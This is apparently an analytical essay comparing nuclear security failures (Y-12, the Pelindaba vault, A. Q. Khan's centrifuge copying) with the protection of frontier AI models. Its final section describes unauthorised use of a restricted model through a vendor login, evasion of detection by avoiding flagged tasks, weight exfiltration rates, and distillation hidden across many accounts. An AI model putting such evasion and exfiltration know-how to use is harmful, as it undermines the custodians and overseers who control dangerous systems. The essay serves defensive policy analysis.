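American officials worried about the vault and offered to help secure it or to convert the uranium into a less dangerous form. Minty says he replied, "Don't you trust the IAEA?" He said that the agency sent inspectors and that the uranium was in a vault under 24-hour surveillance.

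The uranium was under full IAEA safeguards, and inspectors visiting on the morning of 9 November would have found every ingot in place and correctly reported no diversion, but they were not responsible for the hole in the fence or the unwatched cameras.

A separate IAEA team examined security in January 2008, at South Africa's invitation. Under the agency's rules, the government had to approve the public statement about the visit. The IAEA (2008) reported "no evidence that sensitive nuclear areas were under any threat" during the incident, and said that an upgrade plan Necsa had begun in 2006 was an "appropriate basis" for protecting the site. A Necsa spokesman said the team could add nothing to what the company was doing, but the IAEA's statement mentions specific proposals for training and equipment.

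South Africa's nuclear regulator found signs of negligence by some of the guards and ordered more security measures. It also recommended extra patrols, rotating the control room staff and cutting back the vegetation. Necsa dismissed two guards who should have been watching the cameras.

The government eventually accepted American security equipment after Washington offered $8 million towards the cost and threatened to withhold fuel for a research reactor. It refused American security software because it feared the software would give US spies hidden access. A reporter who visited years later found fingerprint scanners at the entrance out of order, and a guard twice waved him through.

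### Y-12

After the July 2012 break-in at Y-12, South African officials could answer American criticism of their security by pointing to a failure in the United States. Y-12, a plant near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes and stores uranium parts for US nuclear weapons. Its planned security budget that year was about $150 million, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

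In the early hours of 28 July 2012, Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed cut through the fences around Y-12's uranium storehouse. They splashed blood on the building, painted on it and beat the wall with a hammer. A single guard arrived about 20 minutes after they reached it, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group. The intruders offered him bread. The damage came to $8,000, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Walli* (2015), the appeal ruling that overturned their sabotage convictions.

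The sensors had worked, and the *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the plant, found that staff knew immediately about several alarms at the storehouse. Almost everything after that went wrong.

An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, although the rules require fixed cameras because an intruder can watch a moving one and stay out of its view. The camera showed the activists cutting a fence, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window or gun port beside it. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning.

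The guard who drove to the scene stayed in his vehicle to take a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he first noticed the activists when they walked up and surrendered. He then let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks, without drawing his weapon.

#### Broken cameras and good reports

Y-12 had both faults from the worked example. A fixed camera covering where the activists got in had been out of order for about six months. Another security feature, which the inspector general did not name, was also not working. It would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody knew how long it had been off, because routine tests checked only that the device was sending a signal.

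Staff had stopped taking alarms seriously because so many were false. An official at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE that runs the weapons plants, told the inspector general that the guards may have become complacent because of the false alarms and the habit of sending an officer to look whenever a device was broken. Officials treated these checks as a substitute for repairs, and in some cases the arrangement was becoming permanent.

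Y-12 was slow to repair cameras partly because, unlike Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, it did not class them as critical equipment. The repair backlog grew because the maintenance staff also had to install a new $85 million security system without any extra people. Different contractors were responsible for the guards and the cameras. Budget cuts had ended nightly patrols of the interior, and NNSA had dropped a planned barrier around the storehouse. Some officials attributed that decision to cost, while another said the building was strong enough without the barrier. The break-in did not test that claim, because the activists had come to protest and did not try to get inside.

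Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment. They told the inspector general that under NNSA's system of contractor oversight, they could not order repairs if the contractor had identified the problem and found a substitute. Their quarterly reports described security as good but relied on the contractors' self-assessments. A May 2012 review by a different DOE office found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it had tested only the alarms.

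After the break-in, NNSA put a single contractor in charge of both guards and equipment, and Y-12 repaired the cameras. By May 2013, the site was reporting far fewer false alarms, according to Oak Ridge Today. The improvement does not seem to have lasted. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (August 2015) found that the new security system had significantly increased false alarms.

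### Nuclear security culture

Broken cameras do not explain why an officer would silence an alarm without looking out of the window. Many people in the field would call the officer's response a failure of nuclear security culture. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which promotes good practice in the industry, defines the term in its *Nuclear Security Culture* as the "beliefs, understandings and practices" that people bring to security, from the board to the general workforce.

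The IAEA's model of this culture rests on two beliefs, that a credible threat exists and that nuclear security is important. The next layer consists of principles such as leadership and professionalism, and above those are 30 characteristics that an assessor can look for. Seventeen of these concern management systems, eight the behaviour of leaders, and five the behaviour of staff. Y-12 had failures in most parts of the model.

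| Part of the model | What it asks for | What happened at Y-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A credible threat exists | Guards took hammering at night for maintenance work |
| Management systems | Maintenance and performance measurement | A camera stayed broken for six months while ratings stayed high |
| Leaders' behaviour | Oversight and use of authority | Federal officials thought they could not order repairs |
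| Staff behaviour | Vigilance and adherence to procedures | An officer silenced an alarm without looking outside |

The belief in a credible threat matters most because nearly everything else in the model is tedious without it. Guards at a uranium store can work for thirty years and never see an attack. If they think one could happen tonight, they have a reason to check the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. A manager who thinks so has a reason to pay for a camera.

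The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* describes how organisations can measure their own security culture. Senior management starts the process and sets up a team from several departments. The team surveys staff, interviews some of them, reads documents such as incident reports, and watches people at work. It then rates each area green, yellow or red, and helps managers write an improvement plan. Staff take part voluntarily and in confidence. The team may find that staff feel responsible for security, merely follow the rules, or do not care, and that some even think security measures are harmful.

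The guide describes several weaknesses of this method. Staff who assess their own organisation are likely to be biased, and even a combination of methods remains "somewhat subjective". The indicators cannot reveal underlying attitudes, and a precise score could mislead. Observations from ordinary working days are often more reliable than those made during a well-publicised assessment, presumably because people behave better when they know someone is checking.

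### A cause, or a label after failure?

Poor security culture is an easy explanation for a break-in, but it can be partly circular. The IAEA defines security culture to include behaviour as well as attitudes, so saying that guards ignored an alarm because of a poor security culture partly repeats that they ignored alarms. For culture to be a cause, an assessor must have been able to find it before the break-in, and it must explain something that the broken equipment does not.

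The inspector general mentioned the idea only once, as the view of "some observers", and attributed the break-in to problems with maintenance, staffing, contracts and oversight, each of which has its own remedy. But he did write that confidence in Y-12's security was unjustified and may have led to complacency.

It is also unclear whether the complacency or the false alarms came first. Suppose a site has 50 false alarms a night and one real intrusion in twenty years, or 365,000 false alarms for each real one. A guard who dismisses every alarm will be right more than 99.999% of the time. He may believe that terrorists want the uranium and still expect any given alarm to be a deer. Better sensors would help him much more than lectures about the threat.

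What investigators found before 2012 is better evidence for culture. The Society of Environmental Journalists (2012) summarises a Washington Post report that classified reviews in 2010 had warned of broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards at Y-12. Some people therefore saw the trouble coming, but the reviewers found it by examining equipment and training and did not need to survey beliefs.

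Y-12's record of cheating on tests is harder to explain as a maintenance problem. In 2004 the inspector general reported that guards may have seen the scenarios for a security exercise in advance. He also received information about similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 he found that guards there had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. In August 2012, a few weeks after the break-in, the DOE sent inspectors to test the guards. Security Magazine reported that someone gave the guards' employer a copy of the questions and that security officers passed them around.

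The cheating looks cultural because it lasted for decades, through changes of staff, and continued after a national embarrassment. Incentives could also explain it, since contractors wanted good ratings and NNSA largely let them rate themselves. Both explanations can be true, because people who see cheating rewarded for long enough may come to regard it as normal. Whatever the staff believe, the remedy is to keep the questions secret and have an outsider run the test.

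The response to the Y-12 break-in shows why it matters whether investigators blame individuals or examine the security culture. Only one guard lost his job, while other employees moved to new posts or retired, according to POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*. POGO objects that this hid systemwide failures. An investigator examining the culture would at least have asked why several people in different places made the same mistake on the same night.

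To test the idea, researchers would first measure culture at many sites and then see which ones do badly in unannounced alarm tests. If survey answers predicted slow responses better than the repair backlog did, culture should count as a separate cause. Until then, the most useful indicators are probably simple ones, such as how many days a camera has been broken and how long staff take to check an alarm. An organisation can measure these every week, and they are harder to fake than survey answers about attitudes.

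### When the leadership is the adversary

All of this assumes that senior managers want the material to stay where it is. They start the IAEA's self-assessment, choose its scope, receive its results and decide what to do about them. If the suspicions about NUMEC were right, the results of a staff survey there would have gone to the people who had arranged the loss.

The IAEA's guide allows a regulator to carry out the assessment instead. That would help against dishonest or complacent managers, but not against a government that controls both the regulator and the site. The staff who misled inspectors at Tuwaitha might have scored well on teamwork, adherence to procedures and information security, which are all in the IAEA's model, but the inspectors needed one of them to go against the group and tell them the truth.

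## A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs: knowledge copied on behalf of a state

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch laboratory that helped to develop gas centrifuges, and part of his job was to translate secret reports about them. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 and used what he had learned to build an enrichment plant. He did this without breaking into a facility or taking any uranium. Later he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and, probably, North Korea.

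### What Khan could see

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a thin tube so fast that the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall. The principle was no secret, but few engineers could build a rotor and bearings that survived the speed. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany pooled their work in Urenco, a consortium they set up under the Treaty of Almelo. Early American studies estimated that a country with little industry would need about eight years, and help from an industrial country, before it could make weapons with centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

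Khan had studied in Delft and taken a doctorate in Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, UCN. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of joining, though he had no clearance to enter it. He went back many times with his employers' consent.

Khan's exact clearance is unclear. *The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, reports that he was cleared only to "restricted" and got access to secret Urenco papers through a misunderstanding, but it also reports that he had clearance up to secret. Perhaps Dutch officials cleared him under national rules but never got the approval that Urenco's three governments required for citizens of other countries. That would fit the file's account of a security officer who had to retire for not telling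 the governments' joint commission about Khan.

In late 1974 UCN gave Khan reports on two advanced German centrifuges to translate into Dutch, and he had them to himself for 16 days. Someone also saw him in the production area at Almelo with a writing pad. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translation.

The Dutch government's secret inquiry of 1979 concluded that Khan could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a website on Dutch nuclear history. It is less certain what he took. Laufer says he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. In a 2006 debate in the Dutch lower house, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economic affairs minister, accepted that Khan had taken knowledge of the suppliers but thought he had probably taken no blueprints. Brinkhorst argued that Khan must have reconstructed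 much of the technology, since he kept asking former colleagues for details. But an engineer who had drawings of most of the parts would also ask for the rest, so the requests show only that Khan's collection was incomplete.

### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, noticed more than anyone else. Decades later, officials reviewed his case in a memo for the Dutch interior minister, *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021). The table combines the memo's dates with Laufer's.

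| When | What Khan was doing | What others noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at his home | Veerman twice rang FDO's parent company anonymously about a foreign colleague |
| October 1975 | Asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Switzerland | FDO moved him off centrifuge work |
| December 1975 | Left for Pakistan | |
| September 1976 | Was running Pakistan's enrichment programme | Veerman gave the parent company's directors a detailed account, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, in the room |
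| Mid-1977 | Wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of secret items | Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management |
| 1979 | Was enriching uranium at Kahuta | The Dutch government held a full inquiry |

Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors while Khan still worked at FDO. The government's inquiry had dated his first warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan left the Netherlands. The officials who reviewed the case accepted that Veerman made the anonymous calls in 1975, but could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

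According to the BVD's notes of a 1979 interview with Veerman, someone at FDO told him that the 1977 letter would be dangerous for the company if the police got it, and that it would be better to burn it. He refused to hand it over. FDO dismissed him in July 1978, citing a lack of work. The National Ombudsman accepted that explanation in 1986, but in 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that he had lost his job because of his warnings.

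According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence was watching Khan soon after he arrived in 1972, but the British file dates the first concerns to 1975. Either way, Urenco's other members learned of the breach very late. According to Hansard (1980), the UK parliamentary record, a British MP asked the prime minister in January 1980 why the Dutch had waited four years to report it.

### From Almelo to Kahuta and Tripoli

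Khan had offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him control of the country's enrichment work, and his plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. This timeline is close to the eight years given in the American studies, with Khan's copying serving as the help from an industrial country.

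When Kahuta moved on to a better centrifuge, Khan had surplus parts for the old one. Iran reportedly received more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies by 1995. Libya bought 20 complete centrifuges in 1997 and parts for 200 more. These centrifuges resembled Urenco's first model, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. In 2000 Libya ordered parts for 10,000 of the newer centrifuges, and about a year later it received drawings of a nuclear weapon. The transfers to North Korea, perhaps in exchange for missile technology, are much less certain.

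In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. Khan later took back much of the confession. In a 2008 interview quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2008), he said that his European and South African suppliers already had all the information and sold it to anyone who would pay.

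### An overturned conviction and an American request

On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam sentenced Khan, in his absence, to four years in prison for taking secret data. On 28 March 1985 the appeal court declared the summons void, which also annulled the conviction, according to *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), a report by the Dutch archive inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie). The summons had gone to an address where Khan was not living.

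Prosecutors dropped the case that August. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister during the 2006 debate, defended their decision, saying that Pakistan would not extradite Khan and that a new summons might also fail to reach him. He added that the appeal had left the substance of the verdict intact. But the appeal court ruled on the summons, so it did not confirm the verdict either.

Ruud Lubbers, who was economic affairs minister in 1975 and prime minister from 1982, suggested another reason for Dutch restraint. In August 2005 he told a radio programme that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan in 1975 and again in 1986, as reported in Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). He described the American attitude as "give us all the information, but don't detain him", and said the Americans would follow Khan and learn more.

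Laufer repeats the claim as fact but dates the two requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lubbers's wording in the interview is also weaker than the headlines. Donner, citing the full transcript, said Lubbers had only speculated that foreign services might have interfered. One of the passages that Slijper (2007) quotes in *Project Butter Factory* does begin with "I think". Johan Remkes, the interior minister, said the security service knew of no such request, though he would not deny that it had been in touch with foreign services about Khan.

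The recollection of Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who worked on Pakistan from the mid-1980s, contradicts Lubbers's account. He told Slijper that Washington constantly raised Khan and his Dutch supplier and that the lack of Dutch action was frustrating. This counts against the 1986 request, but Barlow was not yet working on Pakistan in 1975. Stop Wapenhandel (2005), a Dutch campaign group, noted that the New York Times had reported American requests in December 2004, months before Lubbers spoke. That report could be independent support for Lubbers's account or the source of it.

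The criminal file is missing, though it might not have settled the question anyway. Two of the judges from the trial asked to see it in 2004, but the archivist could not find it. According to Dawn, one of the judges, Anita Leeser, suspected the CIA. The archive inspectorate found poor record-keeping and thought someone might have destroyed the file, but could not rule out other explanations.

The Americans probably did contact the Dutch about Khan, but nobody has produced a document showing that this was decisive, and the Dutch had their own reasons to hold back. Donner said that in 1975 they had suspicions but no evidence that would support a prosecution, and by 1986 the case had already collapsed.

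### Nothing missing, nothing diverted

An inspector who counted every gram of uranium at Almelo in 1975 would have found no trace of Khan's work, because Khan took secrets that FDO kept on paper, which safeguards do not cover, and no uranium. The Dutch government had diverted no uranium either, so safeguards at the plant had no diversion to detect.

A declassified text in the National Security Archive's collection points to the "loopholes" that the affair exposed in the non-proliferation treaty's controls. Better inspections in the Netherlands would not have closed them. Pakistan had not joined the treaty, so inspectors had no general right to visit Kahuta. They had a better chance of finding centrifuges in Iran and Libya, Khan's customers, because both were parties to the treaty, but the IAEA learned of the centrifuges there only years after the first deliveries.

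Physical protection in the 1970s focused mainly on uranium and plutonium. A guard who searched Khan's bag as he left FDO would have found reports that Khan had permission to take home.

Dutch secrecy rules and Urenco's own security arrangements were meant to protect the designs. The British file points to a basic flaw in relying on them. Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see information useful for making bombs, but the clearance process was not designed to judge that risk. Pakistan may not even have been on any list of countries of concern.

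Better vetting at the start might not have helped. The British file contains no sign that Khan took the job to spy, and Remkes said a check with the Belgian security service had found nothing. India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 seems to have changed his mind. He wrote to Bhutto four months later and received the German reports a few months after that. Vetting everyone with access again after the test would have had a better chance of working than the original check.

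### Taking and copying

When Khan copied a page, the original stayed in its folder, so an inventory of every document at FDO could have found nothing missing. Stealing uranium, by contrast, reduces the stock, as it did when Leonid Smirnov carried some out of Luch.

A register of who had borrowed each report would have been more useful, because it would at least have listed the people who had a chance to copy it, though it could not have shown who did. The signs of copying were in Khan's behaviour, such as his questions about work that was not his and his request for photographs. After he left, Pakistan's orders for unusual equipment were a further clue. A custodian's best way to detect copying is therefore probably a colleague like Veerman, but other colleagues are unlikely to come forward if the firm suggests burning the evidence.

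Uranium can sometimes be recovered or removed. The police found Smirnov's stolen uranium at a railway station, and the IAEA removed Iraq's reactor fuel. The Dutch could not have recovered the centrifuge designs by arresting Khan on a later visit, because his staff at Kahuta had already built machines from them. Switzerland later destroyed documents from the supply network, but this did not affect any copies held elsewhere. Urenco also had no way to make the old designs useless.

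A smuggler can also sell a copied design more than once. Khan could sell the same design to Iran, Libya and North Korea and still use it in Pakistan, whereas a thief who sells a kilogram of uranium no longer has it. Each buyer could then pass the design on.

Khan could not use the centrifuge drawings without a factory, a problem that a thief with finished bomb material avoids, whereas copied model weights need only suitable computers. He needed special steel, precise bearings and electronics to control the motors, as well as answers when the drawings left something out. His letters to Veerman and his shopping lists gave other governments a second chance to notice his work after the copying had gone unseen.

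### A thief with a state behind him

Nobody at Urenco had authorised Khan to give its designs to Pakistan, so to the Dutch this was theft, but it was also part of a Pakistani weapons programme. In August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO, a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium contacted a Dutch company seeking the electronics that drive centrifuge motors. Bhutto later gave Khan his own laboratory.

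A lone thief like Smirnov has to find a buyer and avoid the police, but Khan's buyer was his own state, which protected him from arrest. Criminal penalties, which the 1980 convention relies on for stolen material, mean little to someone whose government will not hand him over. The copying did not break a safeguards agreement either, because Pakistan had not promised to forgo nuclear weapons. Neither safeguards nor physical security covered this case, in which a thief had the resources of a state.

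It is harder to say who was behind the later sales. Pakistan's government maintains that Khan acted alone, but Laufer points out that military personnel from Khan's laboratory travelled with him to North Korea, and that defence programmes were exempt from the normal export controls. Khan claimed that a former army chief knew of the North Korean deal, which the general denied. If the government knew, a state was spreading the technology; if not, Khan had taken it from Pakistan in roughly the way he had taken it from the Netherlands.

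### What governments added

Urenco's three governments began to review its security, including the rules for subcontractors, in June 1979, according to Hansard (1979). Brinkhorst said in 2006 that Urenco's security had improved greatly.

International guidance on information took longer. One of the twelve principles in the 2005 amendment to the physical protection convention asks states to keep information confidential if its disclosure could compromise physical protection. That covers a plan of the alarms at Almelo much more clearly than a drawing of a centrifuge. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information*, a 2015 guide, gives more detail on how to classify documents and limit access to people who need them for their work. The guide is voluntary, and limiting access in this way would not necessarily have stopped Khan, because he needed to read the documents he translated.

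Export controls can restrict what a state needs to build the factory that a copied design requires, but they were weak when Khan was buying. A Dutch firm, VDT, shipped 6,200 tubes of special steel to Pakistan between 1976 and 1979. Slijper reports that the economic affairs ministry had known about the deal from the start. When prosecutors took VDT to court in 1984, the case failed because they could not prove that the tubes had been specially developed for centrifuges.

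Governments have since closed much of that gap. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's test, coordinates lists of goods that need a licence, and European Union rules have covered goods with both civilian and military uses since 1994. Officials can also use a "catch-all" clause to require a licence for an unlisted item if they have signs that it is meant for a weapon. Under such a clause, the intended use of VDT's tubes would have mattered more than proof of what they were designed for.

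The controls still depend on every country in the supply chain. Khan's network ordered 25,000 aluminium parts for Libya from a Malaysian company, which later said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Penalties can be mild. Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's from Delft, publicly admitted supplying Pakistan's programme for almost three decades. In 2005 a court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended.

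In the 2006 debate, a Labour member, Luuk Blom, wanted to keep students from countries such as Iran and North Korea away from sensitive subjects. Brinkhorst replied that the Netherlands screened people but did not reject them for their nationality, and that a general ban on sharing knowledge useful for weapons would also hamper research on animal diseases and protective clothing. He conceded that knowledge in people's brains is much harder to control than goods. His objection to a general ban is sound, though Khan's case suggests that a screening system should at least react when a country's circumstances change.

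The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It requires every UN member to control the export, transit and brokering of technology as well as materials and equipment. It therefore applies to Pakistan, which is outside the non-proliferation treaty, and to countries such as Malaysia that had not thought of themselves as nuclear suppliers. But the Council's committee relies largely on states' own reports.

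The resolution also requires states to outlaw attempts by "non-State actors" to obtain or spread nuclear weapons. It defines these as people or organisations "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Khan fits this definition when he was selling nuclear technology, if Pakistan is right that he acted alone. He fits it poorly when he was copying the designs, because once Bhutto had accepted his offer, Pakistan could have said that he was working for the state. The Netherlands would have had to guard the designs and control exports whoever he was working for.

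## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: unauthorised use of a restricted AI

A. Q. Khan had to build a factory before he could use the centrifuge designs he had copied, but in April 2026 a small online group began using Claude Mythos Preview, one of the world's most capable AI models, with little more than a contractor's login. Anthropic, the American company that made the model, had withheld it from general release because it was so good at hacking. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), the group got in on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and was still using it regularly two weeks later. The published accounts report that the group used the model, but not that it copied the weights.

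### A restricted release

In tests, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks that exploited them, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete attacks by morning. Lack of skill normally limits what an intruder can do with a hacking tool, but Mythos supplied much of the skill needed.

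Defenders could use the same ability to fix flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, for defensive work only. Anthropic wanted to give them time to fix flaws before attackers had a model as good, so unauthorised use mattered most in the first weeks.

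David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through these companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Arithmetic supports his view. If 2,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting in someone they shouldn't, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With 200 people it would be 18%.

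One member of the group reportedly worked for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined that member's credentials with information leaked from another AI company to find the model. If so, this person was an insider, though it is unclear whether the job included permission to use Mythos.

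The Next Web calls the case a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. Y-12 had a similar weakness in 2012, when one contractor was responsible for the guards and another for the cameras.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. It said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Most of the other details come from one person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

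| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The group could use Mythos | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| It got in on 7 April | Bloomberg's source, and documents Bloomberg saw |
| It did not use the model for hacking | Bloomberg's source |
| It could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source |
| The access did not spread beyond the vendor | Anthropic's statement, early in its investigation |

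The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access that day, but it can't show when the access began or what else the group had done with the model. The claim that the use was harmless is weaker still, because a member or friend of the group would have good reason to make it.

SiliconANGLE reports that the group avoided hacking tasks so that it would not be detected. Curious hobbyists and patient criminals might therefore have behaved the same way at first. A monitor that looked only for attacks would have missed both. Leonid Smirnov's thefts at Luch similarly didn't show up in the accounts, because he stayed within the permitted loss.

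Anthropic and its vendor should have noticed the unauthorised access. The case became public because someone talked to a reporter. Anthropic's reference to "a report" suggests that it too learned of the access from outside, though its staff may have suspected it earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access.

Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reported that nobody had publicly identified the vendor and that the investigation was continuing. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation. In August it admitted to "a failure of operational security" in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but this was about other incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Three of those incidents also involved a mistake in an outside firm's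 systems.

Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence of a Chinese breach, but his reasoning does suggest that a capable intelligence service could have managed one, since it could recruit or deceive a contractor too.

An outside inspector, like the IAEA's, might have checked whether Anthropic was keeping to its own list of approved users. Counting copies of the weights would not have revealed the unauthorised use. Comparing the list with the vendor's login records might have helped, but a borrowed login would have appeared under the contractor's name. The inspector would have needed to notice something odd in how, when or from where the group used the login. Anthropic had also set the restriction itself, so it had no obligation to give an inspector the kind of access that a state must give the IAEA under a safeguards agreement.

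### Weights, use and outputs

Someone who wants a restricted AI can copy its weights, use it on the custodian's computers, or collect enough of its answers to train another model to imitate it (distillation). The custodian's options after discovery are very different in each case.

| What the thief takes | What the custodian can still stop | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Almost nothing | The whole model, to run and alter at will |
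| Use of the model | All further use, by closing accounts | Answers already received |
| Outputs for distillation | Further collection | The answers collected and any model trained on them |

Unauthorised use is the easiest loss to end, because Anthropic could change the credentials or turn the model off, but the group would keep whatever it had saved. If that included a working attack on a hospital's software, the hospital would remain vulnerable until the flaw was repaired.

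Theft of the weights is much worse than unauthorised use, because the thief no longer needs the custodian and can retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that the theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond to the threat. The custodian's main chance to stop the theft is while the weights are being copied.

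The large size of the weights file makes it slower to steal over a network. Suppose the model has a trillion weights that take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them over a gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the custodian limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days. As at a uranium store, the delay helps only once someone has noticed the copying. The limit also would not stop a thief from carrying the file out on a disk.

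A limit on traffic does little against distillation, because the custodian of an AI that answers questions has to let text out, and text takes little bandwidth. A gigabyte of text, roughly 170 million words, would pass through the slow connection in about 13 minutes.

### Distillation and the six Chinese companies

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and saves the answers. A second model, the student, then learns to predict each answer one word (or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

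loss = −Σ log p(next word in the original model's answer | the question and the words so far).

If the student gives the right next word a probability of 10%, that word adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with only 0.1 at 90%. After enough examples, the student tends to answer similar questions as the original would, although its weights may be entirely different. The copy is partial because the student learns best what the developer thought to ask about.

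On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July.

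They have a point, since developers everywhere use distillation, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether these companies had permission, which the officials' reported answer doesn't settle.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. China's best models trail the American ones by some months, but that doesn't settle the question, because a company that copied and one that did its own research slightly later could both be months behind. A good test would be to train the same model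 with and without the American models' answers. The Chinese companies could do this, but outsiders would have trouble reproducing the test without their data.

Distillation resembles diversion more than theft. A paying customer has permission to ask questions and breaks the rules only by what it does with the answers, much like a state that diverts uranium it was allowed to hold. Distillation is also easy to hide among ordinary use. If a service answers a billion questions a day, and a rival sends a million of them through 5,000 accounts, each account sends only 200 and together they make up 0.1% of the traffic. The company may notice that the accounts' questions are oddly similar, and it can share information with other companies that see the same pattern. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers have channels for reporting distillation attacks to a government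 agency.

### Security levels for weights

In May 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and sorts attackers into five groups by ability. A company reaches a given security level if it could probably stop the attackers in the matching group. The levels resemble the nuclear industry's design basis threat, but they were only recommendations.

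| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
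| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's researchers thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

The Mythos group is hard to place on this scale. Its skill and budget probably belonged at one of the first two levels, but it had help from an insider, which RAND put at the third. The scale also measures how well a company guards its weights, so a company could in principle reach the fifth level and still fail to stop strangers from using the model through a vendor's account, since they wouldn't need to take the weights.

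Nevo and Lahav also contributed to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a broader agenda for which more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked what most needed doing. They put a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents second. The top ten also include two technical protections for weights: running models inside sealed areas of a chip that the rest of the computer cannot read, and building tamper-resistant hardware to hold the weights.

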